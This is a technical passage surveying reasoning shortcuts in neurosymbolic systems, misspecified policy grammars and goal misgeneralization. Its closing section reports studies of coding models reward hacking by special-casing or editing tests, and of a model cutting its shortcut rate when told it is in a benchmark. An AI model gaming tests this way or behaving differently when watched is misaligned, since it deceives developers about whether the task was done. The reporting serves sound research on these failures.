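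A theorem by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth covers systems in which one detector reads k similar parts of an input, such as k digits, and a rule computes an answer from the readings. The rule must give a different answer for each input made up of one repeated value, as addition does with 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The detector's error is then at most of the order of the answer error to the power 1/k. With two digits, reducing the share of wrong sums a hundredfold lowers the upper limit on the share of misread digits only tenfold.

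Designers can also check the rules before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an algorithm that searches for alternative readings of a set of symbols. They prove that if the rules fix the meanings, swapping any two symbols must break a rule, but that rules can pass this test without fixing the meanings. For example, the rules for images of 0, 1 and 2 might require that each digit is one more than the previous one and that 0 follows 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but reading 0, 1, 2 as 1, 2, 0 or as 2, 0, 1 breaks none. A complete check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

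Their proofs assume that different digits have different readings, but networks don't have to read them that way. In a benchmark called MNIST-Half, the training sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If all five digits must have different readings, only the correct readings fit these sums. If two digits may share a reading, a network can also read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. The algorithm can also search for maps in which digits share a reading, and designers need that wider search if they want a guarantee about a neural detector.

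### What networks learned

Marconato and colleagues tested how often three systems learn shortcuts when the training data include every combination of concepts. DeepProbLog computes answers with probabilistic logic, Semantic Loss penalizes a network for breaking the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. For each system, they kept 30 runs that fitted the answers almost perfectly. When the task was adding two handwritten digits, between 83 and 100 percent of these runs had learned a shortcut, but no runs did when the network had to process each digit separately.

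Separate processing was not enough when training pairs were missing. In another task, the systems trained on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 100, for the sums and then for the digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
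| Redrawing the image | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Both, plus a penalty for using few concepts | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Semantic Loss got nearly all the sums right while misclassifying nearly every digit. Its score for sums barely changed when its digit score rose from 0.2 to 47.2, so anyone monitoring only the sums would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

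The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. It scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. A designer who compared only the action scores would pick the version with the lower concept score.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reports that no system trained on the four sums in MNIST-Half read more than 41.1 percent of digits correctly. Zeros and ones make up about 41 percent of the test images, so the best systems probably learned those two digits and misread the rest.

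They did not report accuracy on new sums, but it is easy to calculate for a given shortcut. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four training sums right. If a shift made all 25 ordered pairs of the five digits equally common, the network would get only 8 of them right, or 32 percent.

Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading of the digits, even if different digits may be read as the same number. NeurASP, which combines neural networks with a logic solver, rose to 97.4 percent accuracy when its rules listed the valid digit pairs, but stayed at 41.1 percent when they stated addition in general form. Takemura and Inoue's method reached 68.3 percent, and DeepProbLog remained at 0.2 percent. Rules that determine the right concepts therefore don't ensure that a model learns them.

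A network can also satisfy a rule by never triggering it. In another of their experiments, the training data had no labels for the digit 6, only the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network trained with Semantic Loss never classified the rotated images as 9, so it always satisfied the rule but recognised none of the sixes. A rule such as "if there is lava ahead, turn" has the same weakness, because a lava detector that never fires satisfies it.

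### Remedies and their costs

We can compare several remedies exactly in the driving example. Each row shows how many maps, including the intended one, still fit when one requirement is added to the original rule.

| Added requirement | Maps left |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| The four situations must have different learned concepts | 6 |
| The ambulance's decisions must also be right | 4 |
| Both concepts must match labels, except when a pedestrian and a red light appear together | 3 |
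| Both concepts must match labels in every situation | 1 |
| Each detector may depend only on its own object | 1 |

Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy, but people may have to label every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept. Large pretrained models can supply labels with less human effort, though according to the review they sometimes get even basic concepts wrong. Takemura and colleagues show that a few well-chosen labels can be enough. In one example, images of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have eight possible readings. Labelling the 0 reduces these to two, and labelling the 1 as well leaves only one. This works because each image must always get the same reading, but a flexible network may read it inconsistently.

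Another option is to label a few typical examples of each concept and have the network classify new images by their similarity to these. According to the review, this can exclude as many shortcuts as full labelling if the network's internal representations of the concepts form separate clusters. The representations of pedestrians and traffic lights in a busy street may not form such clusters.

Training on several tasks at once rules out any interpretation of the symbols that fails one of them. Marconato and colleagues trained systems to predict both the sum and the product of a few digit pairs. With Semantic Loss, the digit score was 0.0 after training on sums alone, 76.1 on products alone and 99.8 on both. However, each task needs its own labels, and designers have to find tasks that resolve the ambiguity.

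Sums and products together do not leave only the correct reading of the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, although the review states that they do. A network could still swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, since neither addition nor multiplication depends on order. A third task, saying whether the first digit is larger, would exclude the swap.

Making the network redraw the image prevents it from merging concepts, but the network can still swap them. In the driving example, redrawing leaves six possible maps, one of which swaps pedestrians and red lights throughout. Redrawing also requires a second network and, according to the review, is impractical for complex scenes, where a pedestrian first has to be separated from the background. When redrawing was used alone in the experiment with even and odd digits, it left the digit scores near zero.

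Separate detectors are powerful in principle, but they require an image already divided into objects. For road scenes, that means drawing boxes around the objects by hand or relying on another detector, which makes its own mistakes.

Designers can also add knowledge about the concepts themselves. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds a preference for concepts that fit known relationships, without requiring concept labels. One example of such knowledge, from the review, is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. These facts help only if they distinguish the concepts that the network confuses. Some tasks have no such facts to add. The rules of addition, for example, can't be made stricter without changing what addition means.

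When shortcuts remain, a system can at least reveal them. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that a predictor should be uncertain between meanings that the data cannot distinguish. A method called bears approximates this by training several detectors and encouraging them to learn different concepts that all give correct answers. In the car example, one detector might label pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. Their disagreement shows that both concepts are unreliable, while agreement about green lights suggests that training has settled that concept.

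According to the review, five to ten detectors are enough in practice, and labelling the images on which they are most uncertain reduces the number of labels needed. A coin detector and a wall detector would disagree clearly in a level where the coin had been moved, even if nobody supplied rewards for that level. But the method does not remove any shortcuts, and agreement does not prove that a concept is right, since all the detectors may have learned the same wrong one.

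### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Nearly all these results concern answers about fixed images, not actions. The review describes reasoning shortcuts in reinforcement learning as relatively underexplored. Some earlier agents avoided them by using detectors trained in advance or images already divided into grid cells, so the agents didn't have to learn all of the grounding themselves.

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) gave agents less help. Its grid world contained a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. The agent received its task as a state machine, which tracks the symbols encountered so far and sets the reward accordingly. The agent did not know what the symbols looked like, and learned to recognise them from its rewards while it learned to act. Rewarding only task completion gave too little information for learning to recognise the symbols, so the researchers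 also rewarded progress towards completion.

These agents earned almost as much reward in training as agents that knew the symbols' true meanings, especially when they observed coordinates instead of images. But an agent could earn high reward without learning the right meanings. Suppose the task is to reach the pickaxe and the gem in either order, then the door, while avoiding lava. An agent whose detectors swap "pickaxe" and "gem" can still complete this task perfectly. If its designers then reused the detectors for the task "fetch the pickaxe", it would go competently to the gem.

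Umili and colleagues counted such exchanges. With five symbols, including one for an empty cell, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to assign them. In one group of tasks, an average of 27.3 assignments, including the intended one, were consistent with the rewards for every possible sequence of events. In a group that also included things to avoid, the average was 6. Umili and colleagues call these numbers relatively low, while the 2026 review, which Umili co-wrote, describes the number of shortcuts in such tasks as extremely high. The numbers are low as a share of all assignments, but a learner picking at random among 27 would choose the intended one less than 4 percent of the time. Rearranging the objects would not rule out the other assignments, because they fit the rewards for every possible sequence.

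These experiments used neural networks as policies and made only the task description symbolic, so they do not directly test a grammar for policies. An agent's actions affect what it sees, so an agent whose coin detector fires on the wall will mostly collect experience near the wall. But acting can also provide evidence that a fixed set of labelled images lacks. If the agent touched the wall just above the coin and received no reward, that would be evidence that "coin" does not mean the wall, even in a level where the coin had not moved.

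## When the grammar cannot express the intended policy

Even a grammar with all the necessary terms can fail if a detector responds to the wrong thing, but if the grammar lacks a term, training cannot add it. A grammar that cannot express the intended policy is misspecified, and it can cause goal misgeneralization that an unrestricted learner would have avoided.

### Ripe fruit

A robot sees one fruit at a time and either picks it or leaves it. Its designers want it to pick ripe fruit, which is red, and leave unripe fruit, which is green. But their grammar has a word only for size:

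```
P → A  |  if large then A else A
A → pick | leave
```

Half the fruit is large. In training, 95 percent of the large fruit is ripe and 95 percent of the small fruit is unripe. The robot then moves to an orchard where half the fruit of each size is ripe.

| Policy | Correct in training | Correct after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| pick large fruit only | 95% | 50% |
| pick small fruit only | 5% | 50% |
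| pick everything | 50% | 50% |
| leave everything | 50% | 50% |
| pick red fruit only (not in the grammar) | 100% | 100% |

Training returns the first policy because no other policy in the grammar does better. After the shift, the robot picks large fruit as skilfully as before, but half its decisions are wrong. This fits Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, although Shah and colleagues' stricter one would exclude it because the robot cannot do the intended task.

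In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was always by the wall, so the training data could not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the wall. Here the data do distinguish colour from size, because one fruit in twenty contradicts the size rule. A sample of 59 fruit has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one such fruit. A learner that had words for both size and colour and accepted only a perfect fit would then reject the size rule and return the colour rule. The restricted learner gets the same examples but cannot return the colour rule, because its grammar has no word for colour.

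Collecting more data from the same orchard or inventing new relations would not help, because no combination of size tests depends on colour. Unlabelled fruit from the new orchard would not reveal the problem either. Half of it is large, as before, so the divergence d in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is zero. The problem shows up only in λ, the lowest total error that any one rule achieves across both orchards. λ is 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 with the size grammar and zero with a grammar that includes colour.

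Whether the designers notice the missing word depends partly on how the learner chooses a policy. A learner that requires a perfect fit would find no policy, which is a clear warning. If the learner instead maximizes its average score, it returns a policy that is 95 percent correct, and designers who expect a few labelling errors may think this is as good as possible.

Two checks can distinguish labelling errors from a missing word. The designers can have people regrade the misjudged fruit, which would remove most random labelling errors but leave the errors caused by the missing word. They can also train an unrestricted network on camera images of the same fruit. If it scores well above 95 percent on new fruit from the same orchard, labelling errors cannot explain the program's score. Neither check works if every large fruit in training is ripe and every small one is unripe, because the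 size rule then scores 100 percent and the designers have no sign that a word is missing.

### Proving what a language can express

Designers can sometimes prove in advance that a language is rich enough. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) does so for a family of grid worlds. Each world is a square divided into polygonal regions that allow movement in only some directions. The agent must travel from a starting point to a target region in as few moves as possible, where a move is a straight line within one region.

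The simplest language assigns one action to each region. This is enough for a world of five regions in which the agent spirals inwards to the target. In another world, the shortest path crosses the same triangular region twice, first going right and later left, so no program in this language can follow it.

Shabadi and colleagues' own language specifies where to go next rather than which direction to move in. A program is a series of loops, each repeating a set of instructions until the agent reaches a given edge. A typical instruction is "from this edge, go to the first of these segments that you can reach, as close as possible to this corner". They prove that this language contains an optimal program whenever the agent can reach the target.

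They also prove a limit on the program's length. A world with n regions has at most n² edges, the program needs at most one loop per edge, and the m-th loop needs at most 12m instructions. The total is therefore at most

12(1 + 2 + ... + n²) = 6n²(n² + 1),

which grows in proportion to n⁴ for large n. The limit is generous. With five regions it allows 3,900 instructions, but the spiral program has only five. Shabadi and colleagues leave open whether much shorter programs could come close to the optimum, so the cost of a strict length cap is unknown.

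This result concerns one world at a time, but avoiding goal misgeneralization requires a single program that pursues the intended goal both before and after the world changes. The spiral program is a list of coordinates, and it ends when the agent reaches a particular edge of the target region. If the target moved, the language would contain a different program that is optimal for the new world, but the old program would still take the agent to the old place.

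In planning, a general policy must solve every instance of a problem, whatever the number of objects. *Language-Based Causal Representation Learning* (2022) describes the usual method for learning one. A grammar combines the problem's basic relations into a large pool of features, and the learner builds a policy from these features. They are limited to what a logic with two variables and counting can express.

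That logic can state that a room has exactly two neighbours, but not that three rooms all connect to one another. Suppose one building has six rooms in a ring and another has two separate rings of three. Every room in both buildings has two neighbours, so their features are identical. The intended policy sends one inspector to the first building and two to the second, but a policy that uses only these features must treat the two buildings the same.

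*Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) reports finding general policies in 20 of 34 planning domains. Three of the 14 failures were timeouts, and the other 11 occurred because the grammar could not express the necessary features. In those 11 domains, the result was no policy rather than a wrong one, so the researchers could see the problem.

*Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (2024) describes a way to check for this before training. It converts planning states into graphs, finds pairs that differ with respect to the goal, and tests whether the available features distinguish them. The same check on the fruit grammar would look for two fruit with the same description but different correct actions. But it requires a fuller record of each situation than the grammar uses, so it would find nothing if nobody had recorded colour.

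Neural networks can have the same limitation. Graph neural networks, which process objects and the links between them, cannot distinguish more than the two-variable logic can. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) describes extending them by replacing single objects with groups of k objects. The computation required grows quickly with k, since 50 objects form 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 ordered triples, counting those that repeat an object.

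A language does not always have to contain the best policy. *Language-Based Causal Representation Learning* also reports learned policies that solved every test instance and were nearly optimal, even in domains where no general policy is optimal. An agent that takes a slightly longer route to the coin still pursues the right goal. The fruit grammar is worse because it contains no policy that responds to ripeness itself.

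### The gap between a neural teacher and its copy

Many programs are made by imitating a neural network, and the language may be unable to express what the network does. Rajabpour and colleagues call this the representation gap. The racing experiments in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* show how much it depends on the language. These are median lap times in seconds over 25 runs:

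| Policy | G-Track | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 78.8 | 101.1 |
| Tree that imitates the teacher | 83.6 | 110.6 |
| PID program that imitates the teacher | 108.3 | 163.3 |
| Tree trained with PROPEL | 78.3 | 109.8 |
| PID program trained with PROPEL | 93.7 | 147.3 |

Copying the teacher into a tree made laps 6 to 9 percent slower, while copying it into a PID program made them 37 to 62 percent slower. PROPEL reduced the gap. It repeatedly adds a neural correction to the current program, trains the correction by reinforcement learning, finds a new program that imitates the combination, and discards the correction.

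PROPEL's PID programs drove more slowly but did better on new tracks. Each policy trained on one of five tracks and then drove on the other four, which makes 20 combinations. The PID programs usually finished in 10 of them and the neural policies in 2, though slower driving may again explain part of the difference. The trees generalized better than the neural policies but worse than the PID programs.

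Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, measured the gap on four simulated robot tasks. The table shows each robot's final distance from its goal as a fraction of its starting distance, so lower is better and values near 1 mean failure.

| Policy | Maze | Random goal | Hurdles | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Program that imitates the teacher | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
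| Program of linear formulas, trained on reward | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Program that calls neural skills, trained on reward | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The imitating programs did worse than the teacher on all four tasks. But the programs in the last row matched or beat the teacher on three tasks and came close on the fourth, so using programs did not in itself cause the worse results. Qiu and Zhu point out that the program that best imitates a teacher may not be the best program.

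Suppose a teacher avoids a pillar by steering 1 unit left half the time and 1 unit right the other half, but the grammar allows only one fixed steering angle. Driving straight ahead has an average squared error of 1, while always steering left has an average squared error of 2. The closest imitation therefore drives straight into the pillar, even though the grammar also allows always steering left, which would avoid it.

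The performance gap can also be small. In *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022), a neural policy learned to swing a pendulum upright and balance it, and a one-line program that imitated it performed almost as well. A later program with 121 function calls and arguments imitated the policy more closely but performed only slightly better.

In another test from the same paper, the teacher was itself a program in the language, so there was no representation gap. After ten rounds, the search had found an effective program that behaved similarly to the teacher, but not the teacher's exact program. A performance gap therefore does not prove that the grammar is misspecified, because the search may have missed a program that the grammar contains.

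The absence of a gap doesn't prove the grammar is good, either. In the fruit example, if the neural teacher had also learned to pick by size, the program would copy it perfectly.

### Features that cannot explain a person's behaviour

Robots that learn what people want usually choose among goals built from a small, fixed vocabulary of features. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a person cares about something outside that vocabulary.

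Their robot arm carries a cup, and its three features are efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A goal is a set of weights θ on these features, and C_θ(x) is the cost of a movement x under those weights. The robot assumes that people tend to choose low-cost movements:

P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β C_θ(x)).

If β is 0, the person moves at random, and if it is very large, they are nearly perfect. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β together with the weights θ, using 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. If only low values of β fit the person's behaviour, whatever the weights, none of the robot's possible goals explains that behaviour. The robot can then ask for help or ignore the input.

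Twelve people guided the arm through demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, which was one of the robot's features, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the correct goal. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not a feature, confidence was low for every goal, as intended.

The method failed when a proxy was available. Participants again kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their movements also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot concluded from these with high confidence that the goal was to avoid it. Its confidence stayed low for movements that passed close to the laptop. With all 12 demonstrations combined, its confidence was lower than when the goal really was to avoid the laptop, but it still somewhat favoured that explanation.

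The same model, applied to the fruit example, shows why a good proxy hides the fault. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a large fruit and a small one and always takes the ripe one, but the robot can represent only size. If the large fruit has a cost of 0 and the small one a cost of 1, the model predicts that the person will choose the large one with probability e^β/(1 + e^β). If the person chooses the large fruit in a share p of the choices, the best estimate of β is ln(p/(1 − p)).

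| Choices that match size in training | Estimated β | Loss of accuracy if the match falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 10 points |
| 95% | 2.9 | 45 points |
| 99% | 4.6 | 49 points |

Confidence is therefore highest when a mistake by the robot would do the most harm. A person who really wanted large fruit but chose wrongly 5 percent of the time would also produce an estimate of 2.9. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish missing features from a wrong model of how people behave.

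The method can also give false alarms. Participants who were asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once, so their demonstrations looked noisy even though distance from the table was one of the features. One demonstration was not enough to identify the goal clearly, but all 12 together were.

A second method handles physical corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Confidence is high for a push straight down towards the table, which lowers the cup efficiently, and low for a sideways push that lowers it slightly. In recordings from 12 more people, confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

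A robot that lacks the relevant features can learn the wrong goal from correct feedback. In one example, a person repeatedly turned a cup upright, but the robot's only feature was distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot treated the corrections as feedback about that distance, changed the feature's weight and moved erratically. With an estimated β, it mostly left the weight alone.

Bobu and colleagues compared the two versions in a study with 12 participants and four tasks. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its movements significantly closer to the intended ones (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning. The robot still didn't learn to keep the cup upright, because the method can detect that a feature is missing but doesn't add it.

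### Options a person never had

A robot can also be wrong about what a person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

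A restrictive language for giving instructions can cause the same mistake as a misspecified grammar, even though the robot can represent the right goal. If people can only mention size when instructing the fruit robot, "pick large fruit" is the best instruction they can give. A learner that assumes they could have mentioned colour will conclude that they care about size.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from a limited set, and the robot inferred the person's goal while assuming the person had chosen from a different set. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the mistaken assumption happened to help.

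| Could the person demonstrate the best path? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| yes | smaller than the real one | 0.04 |
| yes | larger than the real one | −0.04 |
| yes | partly overlaps the real one | −0.001 |
| no | larger than the real one | 0.228 |
| no | partly overlaps the real one | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did no harm. The high average in the last row came from a few extreme cases, with a maximum of 24.7. In the worst cases, the person had only poor paths to choose from, and the one they demonstrated was the worst of the paths the robot assumed were available to them. Those paths included shorter ones with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long paths through lava.

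Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two averages cancel. If the person would give the same demonstration from either set, and the two sets are as likely to be swapped as not, then each harmful mistake is matched by an equally likely one that helps by the same amount.

Another test used a more realistic bias. People may consider only paths that end at the goal, because "goal" suggests an end point, while the robot treats the goal as one feature among several. In that test's grid, the person had to demonstrate a long path through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.666.

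If a person chooses something outside the robot's assumed set, the robot can detect the mistake and switch to a safe policy. For mistakes that stay hidden, Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a larger assumed set, which makes the second case in the table more likely and the last, most harmful case less likely. Their evidence comes mostly from randomly generated sets in small grids.

### Widening the grammar

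When no program fits well, the obvious fix is to widen the grammar. Bobu and colleagues suggest switching to a richer set of goals when confidence is low for every goal in the current set. In the fruit example, the designers could require 99 percent accuracy and add words until some program reaches it, and adding `red` would be enough.

But the first word that satisfies the requirement may be another proxy. If 99 percent of ripe fruit in the training orchard faces south and 99 percent of unripe fruit faces north, adding `south_side` would also satisfy it, and the search for new words would stop with colour still missing from the grammar.

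A very wide grammar can hide the fact that a word is missing, even if no other word is a real proxy for it. Suppose the designers add 20 yes-or-no words that have nothing to do with ripeness. These words allow 2^20 descriptions, or about a million. If every description is equally likely, the chance that no two fruit in a sample of 1,000 share one is 62 percent. If none do, a long enough program could list the descriptions of the ripe fruit and score 100 percent in training without learning anything about ripeness. Bobu and colleagues similarly warn that in an expressive space some wrong goal may always fit a small amount of data, so detecting the fault requires a larger and more varied dataset.

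Widening the grammar also makes the search harder. Tarzariol, Gebser and Schekotihin (2021) warn in *Lifting Symmetry Breaking Constraints with Inductive Logic Programming* that too weak a language bias makes a logic-learning problem intractable.

Widening the grammar is therefore safest when designers have a specific reason for each word they add. Fruit that the current program misjudges can provide that reason. Designers who compare the large unripe fruit with the large ripe fruit will probably notice the difference in colour. They should then test the new program on fresh fruit, including large green ones and small red ones. If size predicts ripeness perfectly in training, there are no misjudged fruit to examine, so someone has to find or imagine a counterexample.

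### Adding a neural part

Another fix is to keep the program and use a neural network for what the language cannot express. In Qiu and Zhu's experiments, programs with only linear formulas failed almost completely in the maze and random-goal tasks, but programs that could call neural skills as ready-made commands finished close to the goal.

In the maze, a four-legged robot has to reach one of three goals. The networks were trained in advance to move it up, down, left or right. The program combines them based on the positions of the robot and the goal and two quantities computed from the robot's position. For example, one branch is 95 percent "up" and 5 percent "left". The program is the readable part, and it sets the direction in which the networks move the robot's legs.

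This division limits how a proxy can re-enter the policy. If the fruit robot used a neural network only to grasp fruit, the network could improve the robot's grip but not change which fruit the robot picks. The program would still select by size, so a network used this way would not make up for what the grammar cannot express.

The network can repair this only by affecting the choice of fruit. It could compute a new word, `ripe`, from camera images. But that word would have the same grounding problem as a coin detector trained only by reward, because the network might learn to detect size or the direction of the sunlight instead of colour.

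A neural correction added directly to the program's output gives the least protection. Suppose the agent's action is π(s) + λf(s), where s is what it observes, π is the program, f is the network and λ is a positive number. For any other policy g, the network can produce

f(s) = (g(s) − π(s))/λ,

and the agent then behaves exactly like g. An unrestricted network can therefore restore any proxy that the grammar excludes, provided the network can observe it. Limiting the size of the correction keeps each action close to the program's, but a small steering change at every step can still take a car to a different place.

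PROPEL discards its neural correction and returns only the program, so it cannot return a policy that the grammar cannot express, whether that policy is a proxy or the intended one. In the orchard, the temporary network might learn to pick by colour, but if the grammar has no term for colour, the program that imitates the network most closely would still pick large fruit.

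## Programs written by language models

A neural network that corrects a program's actions can bring back a proxy that the grammar excludes. Large language models are also neural networks, trained on text and code, and people now use them to write policies and to act as agents. A model can propose programs in a small language while a search algorithm keeps the best one, or it can write a policy in a general-purpose language such as Python. It can also choose each action itself, with its output constrained to fit a grammar.

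| Arrangement | What chooses the agent's actions | What the grammar restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Program in a small language | the program | which policies are possible |
| Program in Python or C | the program | almost nothing |
| Model acts, output must fit a grammar | the language model | the form of each output |

If a language model writes a program that then acts as the policy, the model's work is finished before deployment. When that program is in a small language, the agent can't pursue a goal that the language can't express, however the model came to write the program. If the model itself chooses the actions, its network runs at every step, and a grammar for its output doesn't restrict the computation inside the network.

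### Searching a small language

*Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) uses a language model to guide the search for Karel programs. One search method it describes, hill climbing, takes a program, generates several similar ones and moves to one that earns more reward.

A language model can use information that reward does not provide, because its prompt can describe the task in words. For example, the corridor grammar contains `to_coin` and `to_right_wall`, which are both perfect in training. If the prompt asks for the coin, a model might propose `to_coin` nine times as often as `to_right_wall`. A search that keeps its first successful program would then return the proxy, `to_right_wall`, with probability 1/10, compared with 1/2 for a uniform choice. This improvement comes from the description, not the grammar, and a vaguer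 prompt such as "finish the level" might not produce it. Hill climbing could also undo it if reward depends slightly on speed, because the search would accept an edit that saves a step by ignoring the coin.

A wall-only grammar prevents the search from using some of the model's knowledge. The model may propose `to_coin`, but that program is invalid in the grammar, so the search ends with `to_right_wall`. The restriction then causes a failure that the model would probably have avoided in Python. Invalid proposals do occur. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls keeping to the small language a core limitation of the Karel method. Designers could use these proposals to improve the grammar, since a word that the model keeps trying to use may be one that the grammar needs.

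There appears to be little evidence on how programs found this way behave after a shift that separates two goals. The sparse-maze program worked in larger mazes, but the model wrote it in Python. The stair-climbing task with the marker moved below the robot would be a better test. Researchers could run the search once with a prompt that mentions the marker and once with one that gives only the reward, then count how many programs from each run climb away from the marker.

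### Policies in general-purpose languages

*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) presents PromptPO, in which a language model writes several Python policies and a function to evaluate them. The system runs the policies, shows the model the best one and prompts it for a better one. Some of the policies are simple controllers or lists of rules. Others run value iteration, a planning algorithm that computes how much future reward each state can lead to.

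A policy that runs value iteration is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, so allowing policies to be written in Python removes the protection against internal search that a narrow grammar provides. But the objective is written in the code, where a person can read it.

Other projects combine a language model with evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects programs. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) uses a model that can process both images and text. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports that its programs earned less reward on average than neural policies but were easier to interpret. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), the model receives a formal description of a planning domain and two training problems, then writes a Python program meant to solve other problems in that domain. Planning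 problems state their goals explicitly, so the model has much less need to guess them from rewards.

### Passing tests without doing the task

Coding models provide more direct evidence on whether writing behaviour as a program is enough to make it match what was intended. Developers often give a model a set of tests, and the model can pass some of them by special-casing, which means writing code that checks for the exact test inputs and returns the expected answers.

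This is a form of reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as reaching unintended solutions that provide a high reward. Reward hacking differs from goal misgeneralization because the objective itself is faulty. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past a moved coin gets no reward, so the failure still shows up in the reward. By contrast, a program that has memorised the tests passes them all, however badly it does elsewhere.

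*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat when tests contradict their instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The line `if x == 7: return False` passes that test but makes the function incorrect. The researchers told models to follow the instructions when the two conflicted, so they counted every pass as cheating.

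One version of the tasks changed a single expected answer, and another added a test that contradicted an existing one. In the version with one changed answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs in real software, and on 2.9 percent of tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter algorithmic problems.

These rates include models that edited the tests. On the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, OpenAI's models special-cased most of the time, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. Making the tests read-only prevents editing but not special-casing. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but models then did worse on the original tasks.

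Instructions had a large effect. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when the prompt included an instruction to stop and report flawed tests. On contradictory SWE-bench tasks, an option to ask for human help lowered the rate from 54 percent to 9 percent. The programming language stayed the same throughout, so these improvements did not come from restricting what the models could write.

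Newer models differ widely in how often they reward hack. A forum post, *aleval do language models lie about reward hacking*, tested six 2026 models on 103 contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, with up to five attempts at each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 92.2 percent, GPT-5.4 80.6 percent and GLM 5.1 75.7 percent, while Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each passed less than 5 percent. When asked, the three models with high rates nearly always admitted reward hacking. The post interprets these admissions as a sign of confusion about the task rather than bad intent.

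The same model's score can also vary widely between tests. Opus 4.6 passed 3.9 percent of the tasks in that post. But *Reward Hacking*, a summary of a system card from Anthropic, the model's developer, reports a hacking rate of 45 percent on another set of impossible coding problems, or 37.5 percent with a prompt that discouraged hacking. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 37.5 and 20 percent.

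*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports tentative results from an unfinished benchmark of how often models take tempting shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 took them about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. In one task, telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate from 34 to 7 percent, so a low rate in a test that the model can recognise may not carry over to ordinary work.

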